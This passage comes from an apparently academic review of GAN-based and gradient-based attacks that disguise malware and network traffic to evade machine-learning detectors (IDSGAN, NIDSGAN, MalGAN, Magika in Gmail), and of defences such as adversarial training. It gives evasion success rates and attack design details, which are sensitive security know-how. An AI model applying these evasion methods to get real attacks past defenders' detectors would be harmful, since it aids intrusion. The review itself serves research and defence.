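Lin and colleagues trained seven kinds of detector on half of NSL-KDD's training records and gave the other half to the GAN. They then altered the attacks in the test portion. They left out probing, which they regard as similar to denial of service because both are attacks on the network. They pooled the user-to-root and remote-to-local attacks because there are few of either.

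The table gives detection rates in percent. "More frozen" refers to a second experiment in which Lin and colleagues froze additional features they did not consider essential.

| Detector | Denial of service: before | After | After, more frozen | User-to-root and remote-to-local: before | After | After, more frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37 | 0.04 | 25.66 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
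| Naive Bayes | 84.94 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 6.19 | 0.71 | 4.96 |
| Neural network | 82.70 | 1.56 | 48.44 | 4.54 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Logistic regression | 79.85 | 1.23 | 34.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | 75.13 | 0.38 | 10.49 | 12.66 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 73.28 | 1.32 | 25.98 | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22 | 0.92 | 70.97 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Every detector caught between 73 and 85 percent of the original denial-of-service records but no more than 1.56 percent of the altered ones.

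The columns for user-to-root and remote-to-local attacks show very little, because the detectors missed almost all of these attacks to begin with. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training examples. Their summary measure, which is 1 minus the ratio of the detection rate after evasion to the rate before, obscures how low the starting rates were. It gives 100 percent for logistic regression, whose detection rate fell only from 0.64 to 0.00 percent. Only the decision tree, which initially detected 12.66 percent, had much detection to lose.

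In the experiment with more frozen features, the generator could alter 11 features of a denial-of-service record instead of 23. Detection recovered to 71 percent for the nearest-neighbour model, close to its original 77, and to 48 percent for the neural network. Naive Bayes still caught less than 1 percent. The models' different methods may explain the gap. A nearest-neighbour model compares the whole record with stored examples, and a record that keeps 30 of its 41 values is probably still close to other attacks. Naive Bayes scores each feature separately and multiplies the results, so a few extreme values can outweigh the rest.

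Lin and colleagues picked the extra frozen features at random and reported only one choice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how many features are frozen from the effect of which ones. It does show how much the attack's success depends on the list of essential features. If that list is too short, the attack may be much weaker than the first experiment suggests.

Like the MalGAN paper, the 2018 version of IDSGAN gives no false positive rates and has no control with random changes. A version that Lin, Shi and Xue published in 2022 adds a comparison with other attacks and reports that IDSGAN did better.

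### NIDSGAN's limits on changes

Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) argued in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* that IDSGAN, first released four years earlier, had made the attacker's task too easy. Their system, NIDSGAN, limits the kind and size of the changes it makes to traffic.

Some features must stay fixed because of the type of attack, others because of the protocol (a connection that doesn't use TCP, for instance, has no TCP flags to set), and the generator may not touch categories such as the service at all. Every altered value must also stay between the lowest and highest values that the dataset contains for that type of attack. The limit on size comes from the generator's loss, which has three parts:

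$$L_G = L_{\text{adversarial}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, L_{\text{perturbation}}$$

The constants α and β set the weight of the second and third parts. The first part is low when the target detector, or a substitute for it, labels the altered record benign. The second comes from a discriminator that tries to tell altered attacks from real ones, so it rewards changes that leave the record looking like a genuine attack. IDSGAN has nothing of the kind. The third part penalises changes above a budget ε:

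$$L_{\text{perturbation}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2 - \varepsilon)\big]$$

Here Δ*x* is the list of changes to the features, and ‖Δ*x*‖₂ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change within the budget ε incurs no penalty. Zolbayar and colleagues set ε at 0.3, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This budget covers all the features together, unlike the per-feature budgets of FGSM and PGD. Moving one feature by 0.3 would use it up, as would moving ten features by about 0.09 each.

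Whether a shift of 0.09 is small depends on the feature. Durations and byte counts often include a few enormous values, so scaling puts nearly all the others close to 0. That shift can then be many times the typical value.

The second part of the loss uses an improved form of Wasserstein GAN. Zolbayar and colleagues tested this choice by replacing it with an ordinary GAN. On NSL-KDD, with 1,200 records to train the substitute, the Wasserstein form succeeded 75 percent of the time and the ordinary GAN 52 percent. With 10,000 records, the rates were 96 and 91 percent. On CICIDS2017, the gap was small throughout.

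### Three levels of access

Zolbayar and colleagues attacked three neural networks: AlertNet and DeepNet, which came from earlier research on intrusion detection, and IdsNet, which they built themselves. All three sort traffic into several classes, one of them benign. The attack succeeds when the network labels a record benign that it had previously labelled malicious.

NIDSGAN's success rate averaged 99 percent in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the detector's training data and parameters. It averaged 85 percent in the black-box setting, where the attacker has at most 10,000 records and sees only the detector's labels, and 70 percent in the restricted black-box setting, where the attacker starts with at most 740 records.

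These averages combine very different results from the datasets. On CICIDS2017, success never fell below 90 percent, even when the attacker had only 140 records. On NSL-KDD, it was 19 to 27 percent with 140 records and 51 to 60 percent with 740. Further queries to the detector raised the 740-record range to between 64 and 70 percent. The 70 percent average is therefore close to what NIDSGAN achieved on NSL-KDD alone with those queries.

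Zolbayar and colleagues give several reasons why CICIDS2017 is easier to attack than NSL-KDD. About four-fifths of its traffic is benign, against roughly half of NSL-KDD's, so detectors trained on it may lean towards the benign label. It is also far larger, which tends to widen the permitted range for each feature, since that range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the data.

Engelen and colleagues found mislabelled attack flows in CICIDS2017, which could widen the ranges further. It seems likely that NIDSGAN took its ranges from the uncorrected release, in which case some of the permitted values come from flows that were never attacks.

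In the white-box tests on CICIDS2017, changes smaller than 0.1 got nearly all denial-of-service, port-scan, password-guessing and infiltration flows past IdsNet, but only 5 percent of botnet flows. According to the paper, this is because botnet and web attacks are among the smallest classes, which leaves little room for changes within the permitted ranges. Class size can't fully explain the result, since infiltration is an even smaller class and was easy to disguise.

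The attack also transferred to other kinds of detector. Zolbayar and colleagues took records made to fool AlertNet and DeepNet and tried them on four older types of model. The success rates were:

| Detector | CICIDS2017 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 66% | 67% |
| Support vector machine | 75% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 66% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 73% | 46% |

### The case against IDSGAN

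Zolbayar and colleagues ran IDSGAN, NIDSGAN and AdvGAN, a GAN attack designed for image classifiers, against the same target. With no limits on the changes, all three succeeded every time. When each attacker had 60,000 records and every altered record had to obey NIDSGAN's limits, AdvGAN never succeeded, IDSGAN succeeded 19 percent of the time and NIDSGAN 96 percent. With only 740 records, NIDSGAN's success rate fell to 75 percent, while IDSGAN's stayed at 19 percent.

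IDSGAN's score did not change when its data shrank by a factor of 80, so a lack of data did not limit it. Its generator learned to make large changes, most of which NIDSGAN's limits forbid. The test is good evidence of how far IDSGAN's near-perfect results depended on unlimited changes, but weaker evidence of which design is better, because NIDSGAN trained under the limits that the test imposed. NIDSGAN also used its extra queries in the 740-record test. Its 75 percent score there is slightly above the 64 to 70 percent that the same paper reports for its three detectors with that many records, so the two setups probably differ in some way.

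Zolbayar and colleagues also object to IDSGAN's data split. Lin and colleagues trained their detectors on only half of the NSL-KDD training records, which may have weakened the detectors and made evasion easier. They gave the other half, more than 60,000 records, to the attacker. Zolbayar and colleagues consider that close to a white-box attack, since real attackers seldom have so much traffic of the kind the defender trained on.

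The criticism of the attacker's data is fair, though it also applies in part to NIDSGAN, whose black-box attacker samples up to 10,000 records from the training portion of the same public datasets. This sample is much smaller, but it comes from the same simulated network as the defender's data. An outside attacker would have to collect similar records without help.

Zolbayar and colleagues' last objection concerns the frozen features. They call the older work from which IDSGAN took its list of essential features only marginally related, and argue that the features an attack needs can vary from one network to another. Lin and colleagues' own experiment with extra frozen features partly supports this, since the results depended sharply on the list. NIDSGAN's rules are stricter, and roughly doubled the size of the change needed for the same success in the white-box tests. These rules still apply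 to feature vectors, and Zolbayar and colleagues left the replay of altered traffic on a real network to future work.

### Other GANs for traffic records

Neither paper's main results show how much random changes alone would achieve. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) compared random changes with a GAN and two search methods, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm. They tested each against eleven detectors on NSL-KDD and on UNSW-NB15, a more recent dataset of simulated traffic from Australia. They allowed changes to only 29 features on NSL-KDD, most of which could only increase, and 23 of 196 on UNSW-NB15.

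The table shows the average share of attack records that the eleven detectors labelled normal.

| Method | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 36.83% | 5.00% |
| Random changes | 58.31% | 63.17% |
| GAN | 66.40% | 49.85% |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.92% | 73.71% |
| Particle swarm | 57.13% | 63.23% |

On NSL-KDD, the GAN's advantage over random changes was modest on average but large against some detectors. It got 86 percent of attacks past the neural network, compared with 39 percent for random changes. On UNSW-NB15, the GAN did worse than random changes on average and beat them on only four of the eleven detectors, each time by less than one percentage point. The random method had some guidance, since it tried many changes to each record and kept the best one. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the evasion in such studies comes from detectors that fail on almost any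 unusual record. Against decision trees, random changes alone evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time on both datasets.

The detectors in this study were also weak from the start. Alhajjar and colleagues did not try to tune them, and the detectors missed more than a third of the unaltered attacks in NSL-KDD.

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division into fixed and changeable features, with a GAN whose discriminator votes alongside three other models. The reported attack is much milder than IDSGAN's. On NSL-KDD, it lowered the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, by about 21 points for the worst-hit of seven ordinary detectors and by less than one point for the nearest-neighbour model.

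An F1 score depends on the proportion of attacks in the test data, so these figures cannot be compared with IDSGAN's detection rates, and they may not be fully comparable with each other. On UNSW-NB15, the decision tree's score rose from 57.69 to 63.18 on the generated traffic, although the accompanying text describes a decline.

Nearest-neighbour models resisted GAN-generated attacks comparatively well in several of these studies. They recovered most in IDSGAN's experiment with extra frozen features, attacks succeeded least often against them in NIDSGAN's transfer test on NSL-KDD, and their performance barely changed in Soltani and colleagues' results. On UNSW-NB15, Alhajjar and colleagues' GAN got only 4 percent of attacks past a nearest-neighbour model, about the same as with unmodified attacks. This resistance seems specific to GAN-generated samples, however. In the same study, the genetic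 algorithm evaded the same kind of model 68 percent of the time on NSL-KDD and 65 percent on UNSW-NB15.

IDSGAN needs a separate generator for each category of attack. A Dalhousie University thesis, *A Wasserstein GAN Based Framework for Adversarial Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Systems*, simplifies the training with a conditional GAN, which takes a label as an additional input. Of the eight detectors tested, a convolutional neural network was the most robust.

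*Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, describes a GAN that disguises distributed denial-of-service attacks. The attack keeps altering its profile by changing how many features it modifies or by swapping one feature for another. The detection rate fell as low as 5.23 percent with the first method and 3.89 percent with the second. The review also covers Gen-AAL, an early GAN attack on black-box detectors, which Zolbayar and colleagues criticize for ignoring the rules that real traffic must obey.

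*DEMGAN* (Xu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports average evasion rates against five detectors of 97.42 percent on one public dataset and 87.51 percent on another. Such rates are common in this literature, but each depends on which features the generator could alter and by how much. In NIDSGAN's comparison, the same generator scored 100 percent under one set of rules and 19 percent under another.

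## Whether altered feature vectors correspond to working attacks

MalGAN, IDSGAN and NIDSGAN all output feature vectors, and their evasion rates measure how a detector labels those vectors. No vector in the three papers was turned back into a program or a connection. Lin and colleagues present IDSGAN as an academic exercise that uses benchmark records, not raw traffic.

In practice, an attacker sends a program or network traffic, and the defender's software computes the feature vector from it. An evasive vector is therefore a threat only if some working attack would produce it.

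### From a vector back to a program

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formally describe the gap between altering a feature vector and producing a working attack. They start from a feature mapping φ, which takes an object *z*, such as an app, and returns its vector *x*. For software, this function generally can't be run backwards. Different programs can share a vector, some vectors match no program, and the function has no gradient that would show how to edit the program.

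An attacker who has found a useful change δ to the vector must still find a change *T* to the program that produces it, and *T* usually alters other features as well. Suppose δ adds a call to one operating system function. The call needs valid parameters and perhaps some imported code, and both may switch on further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η:

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

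The attacker chose δ to lower the malicious score, but η can raise or lower it, and for software the attacker generally cannot calculate the effect of η in advance.

The attacker must also be able to make the change automatically. The altered program must still do what it did before and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any clean-up before the detector runs. MalGAN's add-only rule mainly helps preserve the program's behaviour. The attack by Grosse and colleagues, which adds entries to an Android app's manifest, also preserves behaviour, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could undo it by detecting permissions the app never uses.

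"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" proves that a feature-space attack is necessary for a real one. If no permitted change to the feature vector gets it past the detector, no change to the program will either. A feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker also knows how to give the features any permitted values. Attackers can do this with photographs, where each pixel can change independently, but seldom with software.

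Attackers can still turn altered feature vectors into real apps. Pierazzi and colleagues built an automated attack on Android apps and tested it with a dataset of about 170,000 apps. It targeted the linear detector published with DREBIN and a hardened version of it. Whenever the tool processed a malicious app without crashing, the detectors labelled the altered app benign. Each app took only minutes on average. The attacker knew the detector's parameters, and the researchers tested whether the altered apps still worked only by checking that they installed and started on an emulator.

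### Dependencies between features

Altering a network record's features can produce a record that no real connection could have. Suppose a flow has 6 packets from the initiator and 4 in reply, so the total is 10. FGSM changes each feature separately, so if the loss gradient is positive for the packet count in each direction but negative for the total, the altered record might show 7, 5 and 9, even though 7 and 5 add up to 12.

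Categorical features cause a similar problem. Preprocessing usually turns the protocol into three yes/no features, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, and exactly one of them must be 1. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, FGSM adds amounts such as 0.1 to yes/no features, so a record can end up with 0.9 for TCP and 0.1 for UDP. Rounding fixes this, but a UDP record can still have TCP flags.

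Other dependencies between features are harder to spot. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The attacker also has little control over the number, size and timing of reply packets, because these depend on the machine under attack.

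### Counting invalid records

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned such rules from data and counted how many altered records broke them. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes those that real records violate. On a version of NSL-KDD cut from 41 features to 11, 5,330 rules remained. Across NSL-KDD and a dataset of phishing websites, up to 82 percent of the altered examples broke at least one rule. When PGD took more than ten steps of 0.01 each, at least 60 percent of its output was invalid on both datasets.

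The rules used to reject records were the loosest set the method could learn, chosen to give the attacker the benefit of the doubt. But the method can still learn a false rule if the data happen to contain no exception to it, so some of the rejected records may be possible.

They also tried to repair the invalid examples by changing a few more features, and counted any they could not repair as correctly classified, since no attacker could send them. In one experiment, enforcing the rules this way restored the detector's accuracy by 34 percent.

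Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven standard attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD and found that up to 80.3 percent of the altered records were invalid. Removing the invalid records lowered their measure of severity by between 52 and 99.8 percent for most of the attacks. FGSM and PGD were poorly suited to the task because they change nearly every feature at once, while an attack that changes only a few did better. Against a nearest-neighbour model, however, removing invalid records raised one attack's severity score by about 9 points.

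The filter Grini and colleagues describe checks yes/no values and whether the service and flags suit the protocol, but not whether totals match their parts, so some records that pass may still be impossible. An earlier study, *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, also found that a large proportion of the records produced by leading attack algorithms were invalid.

These counts mostly concern gradient attacks and do not transfer directly to GANs. IDSGAN, for example, rounds its binary features and leaves the protocol unchanged, so it avoids the crudest errors. The closest equivalent for GANs is the test in which most of IDSGAN's records failed under NIDSGAN's limits.

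### The cost of obeying the constraints

The constraints make evasion harder but don't rule it out. In Zolbayar and colleagues' white-box tests on NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017, NIDSGAN needed about twice as large a change to reach 80 percent success when it had to obey the constraints. The constraints keep the generator from changing the features that matter most to the detector, so it must make larger changes to less important ones. They reduced success most when only small changes were allowed, and success still came close to 100 percent when the allowed changes were large enough.

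NIDSGAN's rules do not require a total to equal the sum of its parts, so a record can satisfy all of them and still be inconsistent. Zolbayar and colleagues left tests on live traffic to future work.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) goes further, requiring whole numbers of packets and bytes, and no more retransmitted bytes than total bytes. It states that a record meeting these rules may still be impossible for any attacker to produce.

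A GAN's vectors can also help an attacker who alters the traffic itself. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) used such vectors to guide a search for altered traffic that would evade Kitsune, an anomaly detector. GAN vectors usually raised evasion by 10 to 20 percent over ordinary benign vectors, though most of the evasion came from the search itself.

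### Whether real attackers work this way

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

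They also obtained data from a security company's deployed phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 web pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a closer look at some of the rest turned up tricks known for decades. The sample leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have confidently scored it as benign.

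Their argument centers on the queries, money and human effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Real systems also have several layers. The first layers of Facebook's spam detection are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and the final verdict is not immediate. An attacker could hardly send such a system the million or more queries that MalGAN appears to need.

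elShehaby and Matrawy reach a similar conclusion about network detectors. They reviewed attacks published since 2022 and singled out three that work on real traffic, need no inside view of the model and try to keep the attack functioning. Each had a catch. Random changes made without feedback can make an attack easier to detect. Guessing the detector's behaviour from indirect signs, such as its response times, is unreliable because those signs vary for unrelated reasons. The third attack, by Islam Debicha, assumes that the attacker holds half of the target's training data. Debicha draws the opposite conclusion from the same work, that fooling these detectors under realistic constraints is "entirely possible".

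elShehaby and Matrawy also tested how quickly an attack goes out of date. They retrained three detectors daily on ordinary data and attacked them with gradients from an earlier day. The attacks did serious damage on the first day, but after one retraining all three detectors were back above 90 percent accuracy. This suggests that stale attacks lose much of their force. It does not show that the retrained detectors were more robust, because the experiment did not attack them with fresh gradients.

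*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the finding that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

None of these studies documents a case of GAN-made malware or traffic evading a detector outside research. Such cases could go unrecorded because a generated sample has no obvious mark of how it was made, defenders mostly study what they catch, and incident databases depend on reports. The lack of documented cases suggests that such attacks are rare or unnecessary, but it cannot show that none has happened.

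### A test on Gmail's attachment scanning

Researchers with permission have carried out a successful gradient attack against a system in everyday use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks attachments for malware. They agree that real attackers have seldom used gradients, because there is usually an easier way, but argue that the gradient attack was the sensible choice against Gmail.

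The weak point was Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right specialised scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file goes to a scanner that is not looking for that kind of malware. Google had published Magika's parameters and used the same ones in Gmail, so the attack was white-box.

Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika 90 percent of the time by changing 5 bytes when they ignored whether the file would still work. When the file had to stay valid, reaching 90 percent took 13 bytes, measured on seven common formats. The two tests used different sets of files, but the constraint made the attack harder by an amount in the same range as in NIDSGAN. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own, though this required some special conditions, including a sample that common antivirus scanners already missed.

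They then tried several defences. Keeping a retrained model private cut the attack's success rate to 35 percent when 10 bytes were changed, but an attacker who trained more substitute models could raise it most of the way back. Training on worst-case changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent, and raising the limit to 15 bytes lowered it below 90 percent. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit still succeeded almost every time.

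Google's deployed defence scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of the AES cipher, before the model processes them. An attacker with 512 substitute models then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. This attacker lacked the key and the deployed parameters, whereas the original attacker had full access, so the two results measure different threats. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has full access, or who can make many queries, could still succeed. The defence makes the public model much less useful to attackers, but it does not make the deployed model robust to small changes.

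### What a feature-space test can tell a defender

A feature-space test can make a detector look weaker than it is if the test's rules leave out a dependency, because it then counts records that no traffic could produce. Grini and colleagues warn that such results can misdirect defence spending. The test can also make a detector look stronger than it is if the perturbation budget is too small to include changes that a real attacker could make. Nasr and colleagues point out that a malicious file with a thousand altered bytes is still malicious.

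Under Pierazzi and colleagues' necessity theorem, a low success rate is more informative than a high one. If the rules allow everything a real attacker could do and a thorough search still finds no evasive vector, no real attack exists within those limits. Zaro's exact solver provided this assurance for random forests, within its budget and its list of changeable features. A high success rate under loose rules gives only an upper limit on what real attacks could achieve.

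Sheatsley and colleagues note that a system could discard records that break the rules. It would rarely need to in a working network, because the defender's software computes each vector from real traffic. Training a detector to catch impossible records may therefore do little to protect it against the attacks it will face.

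## Training detectors on generated samples

Researchers have reported large gains from training detectors on attacks disguised by a GAN, but their tests differ so much that the gains are hard to compare.

### Generate, label, retrain, test

The defender starts with a trained detector and trains a generator, usually against that detector. The generator then alters malicious samples from the training data, and the defender labels each result malicious because the original was malicious. Next, the defender trains the detector again on the original and generated samples together:

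$$\min_\theta \; (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[L(\theta, x', \text{malicious})\big]$$

Here *L* is the detector's ordinary loss, θ its parameters, and λ the weight given to the generated samples *x′*, which stay fixed while the detector trains. Finally, the defender tests the new detector on altered samples and checks that it still works on unaltered ones.

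Labelling the generated samples takes little work, because nobody has to run the altered attack and watch what it does, but the labels may be wrong. Chaitou, Robert and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation*, point out that if the generator's rules don't guarantee that an altered record is still an attack, some records labelled as attacks may describe normal traffic. Training on those records teaches the detector to raise false alarms. The defender could run every altered attack to check it, but that would take so much work that the method would lose its main advantage.

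Balancing the training data calls for a generator that learns to imitate real records of a rare attack class, while teaching the detector about evasion calls for one that learns to get past a detector. Many researchers hope that one set of samples will do both, as *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier* (2020) proposes. But a better score on unaltered rare attacks does not measure resistance to evasion. Abdulazeez (2026), in *Dual-GAN Framework for Adversarial Robust Intrusion Detection Systems*, objects that existing work on balancing measures performance on clean data and ignores resistance to attack.

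To interpret a result, it matters most where the altered test samples came from. New samples from the generator used in training are the easiest to make. Retraining that generator against the new detector before the test shows how the detector handles an attacker who adapts. An attack of a different kind tests whether the detector learned more than the patterns of one generator.

### MalGAN's ten rounds

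Hu and Tan tested the defence in the paper that introduced MalGAN, using a random forest because it was a strong detector. After they retrained the forest on MalGAN's output, it caught 100 percent of the altered malware, including altered versions of the test programs. They then continued training MalGAN against the retrained forest, and the forest's detection rate fell to 0 percent. They alternated the two steps ten times and got the same result each time.

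The forest had learned something general about the generator's output, since it recognised altered programs outside its training data. But the generator could change its output faster than the forest could learn it. MalGAN needed only one pass through the data to retrain, compared with about 40 for its initial training. At the scale of the main experiment, one pass uses roughly 32,000 verdicts on malware from the new detector.

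Hu and Tan also argue that the defender is always behind, because an antivirus company has to collect and label many altered samples before it can retrain, while attackers can start attacking the new detector as soon as they have a copy. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which they cite, had found retraining effective even against repeated attacks.

The experiment doesn't rule out retraining as a defence. Hu and Tan don't say whether each new forest also trained on the samples from earlier rounds, or whether the tenth forest still caught the samples from the first round. If each forest trained only on the latest samples, the generator could have evaded it by reusing a method that worked in an earlier round. They also don't report how many benign programs the retrained forests flagged.

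*SIGMA* (2019) uses the same alternation to train network detectors. In each round, a GAN and some search methods generate new attacks, and the detector trains on them. The rounds stop when the detection rate on newly generated attacks no longer improves. Before this training, a random forest that was 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary records detected none of the GAN's attacks. Because the stopping rule is based only on attacks from these generators, other attacks may still evade the trained detector.

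### New generators against a hardened detector

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks For Launching and Thwarting Adversarial Attacks*, used a GAN to evade a network detector and then to "inoculate" it, and concluded that this made the detector more robust. Their generator, like IDSGAN's, kept the features essential to each attack fixed, and the defence was aimed at that kind of attack. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Def-IDS*, criticise the method because it needs a separate GAN for each class of attack and because the 2019 paper gives little detail on how to set up the retraining.

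Chaitou and colleagues tested the defence more thoroughly in 2022, using NSL-KDD and freezing the same features as IDSGAN. The defender used its generator's output only once the generator had reduced the detector's success on denial-of-service records by at least 99 percent. They then added generated records amounting to 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the size of the original data. They attacked each hardened detector with 50 new generators, each trained against it for ten times as long as the defender's.

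Evasion here means the proportional fall in the detection rate, as in IDSGAN. The unhardened detector missed almost all the altered attacks. Average evasion was still about 61 percent with twice as much generated data as original data, but it fell to about 17 percent with five times as much and 9 percent with ten times as much. At ten times, the detection rate on unaltered attacks fell from 85.1 to 82.2 percent, while precision (the share of alarms that are correct) rose slightly. The main drawback was training time, which grows in proportion to the data.

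This is the best result for generated-sample training against an attacker who responds, and it looks very different from the result of MalGAN's ten rounds. Several differences in setup could matter. MalGAN's generator kept what it had learned from earlier rounds, while each of the 50 attackers here started from scratch. MalGAN could also add any of 160 features, whereas these generators could change only 23 features of a record.

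However, the 9 percent average could include some very successful attackers. In *Assessing adversarial training effect on IDSs and GANs*, Chaitou, Robert and colleagues (2021) found that GANs evade detectors either very well or poorly, with almost no cases in between. More training resources mainly raise the chance of getting a good generator. If that pattern holds here, four or five of the 50 generators could be beating the hardened detector almost every time. A real attacker could train many generators and keep the best one, as the defender did. *Intrinsic weaknesses of IDSs to malicious adversarial attacks and their mitigation* likewise describes the performance of known countermeasures to GAN attacks as "either remarkable or poor".

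In the 2022 study, Chaitou and colleagues also examined which attack records a defender should alter. Some denial-of-service records become identical to a normal record in the training set when only their non-essential features change. The detector has learned to classify such records as normal, so these attacks are the easiest to disguise. These records made up 3.74 percent of the denial-of-service records. No probing record had this property, and all 50 generators failed completely against a detector for probing. Chaitou and colleagues take this contrast as support for their explanation, but the support is weak because the generators could change only 13 features of a probing record.

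Their direct experiments are more convincing. With generated data at twice the original size, removing the fewer than 1 percent of normal records that an attack could imitate lowered average evasion from about 61 to 43 percent. Making the easily disguised attacks 20 to 50 percent of the altered samples lowered evasion to about 40 percent. At 75 percent the benefit disappeared, because the detector saw too few examples of the other attacks. Relabelling the imitable normal records as attacks lowered evasion only to about 57 percent. Choosing samples carefully can therefore replace a good part of the extra data, but the experiments covered only one attack category in an old dataset.

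### Tests with attacks that the GAN did not make

*GADoT* (Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues, 2022) hardens LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The method's GAN trains only on benign traffic, without interacting with the detector, and learns to produce benign-looking samples. For each of 12 features, the method copies the training data and replaces that feature in the attack samples with values from the GAN. The detector trains on all the copies together.

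They kept the GAN separate from the detector because, they argue, a detector that influences how its training attacks are generated can learn to make those attacks weak instead of learning to withstand strong ones. They also expected attackers to imitate normal traffic, so they wanted training samples that do the same.

For the test, they altered recorded attack traffic by hand and ran it through the detector's own feature extraction, so every vector came from valid packets, which avoids the main problem of feature-space tests. They compared GADoT with two other ways of making training samples: taking replacement values from real benign traffic, and using FGSM. The table shows the percentage of attack flows that the detector missed. The first two rows are for floods of connection requests and the last two for floods of web requests.

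| Altered features | No hardening | GADoT | Real benign values | FGSM samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header flags | 50.71 | 0.03 | 50.71 | 50.71 |
| Header flags, packet length and number of packets | 58.43 | 0.00 | 4.31 | 56.57 |
| Packet timing | 61.50 | 1.77 | 16.59 | 31.24 |
| Packet length and number of packets | 10.24 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 20.19 |

GADoT did best in every row. The comparison with real benign values is the most useful because it shows what the GAN adds. Abdelaty and colleagues explain that training on real benign values failed on header flags because the detector could learn only about values that occur in benign traffic. The GAN produces a wider range of values. GADoT also coped with changes to several features at once, although it was trained on changes to one feature at a time.

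The gain came with more false alarms. On unaltered connection-request floods, the detector still caught every attack, but its precision fell from 99.85 to 97.39 percent. False alarms rose from about 1.5 to about 27 for every 1,000 attack flows caught. They did not increase on the web-request floods, though the test traffic for these came from CICIDS2017, which was also one of the three sources of training data.

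Abdelaty and colleagues also fixed the test attacks in advance. They chose alterations known to cause trouble for detectors, all of them to features that GADoT covers in training, and did not search for changes that would evade the hardened detector. They considered FGSM attacks unrealistic because an outside attacker cannot feed vectors directly into the model. That is a fair point about FGSM applied directly to vectors, but the study therefore did not measure resistance to gradient attacks. The poor results of FGSM training do not measure it either, because the FGSM-trained detector had trained on small changes aimed at one model and was tested on samples whose feature values had been replaced outright.

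Wang and colleagues did test a GAN-trained detector against gradient attacks. They used the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, trained one GAN on all the traffic classes, and added 10 percent more samples to each class. They ran four attacks on a substitute detector, each limited to changes of 2 percent: FGSM; BIM, a multi-step version of FGSM; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the detector's boundary; and JSMA, which changes the most influential features. Half the altered samples were normal traffic, so accuracy covers both missed attacks and false alarms. The table gives accuracy in percent for the original detector and three hardened ones.

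| Attack | No hardening | GAN samples | Gradient-attack samples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 41.3 | 62.8 | 92.7 | 97.4 |
| BIM | 42.5 | 59.7 | 93.4 | 98.1 |
| DeepFool | 43.4 | 64.2 | 93.1 | 98.3 |
| JSMA | 32.8 | 71.3 | 92.3 | 97.9 |

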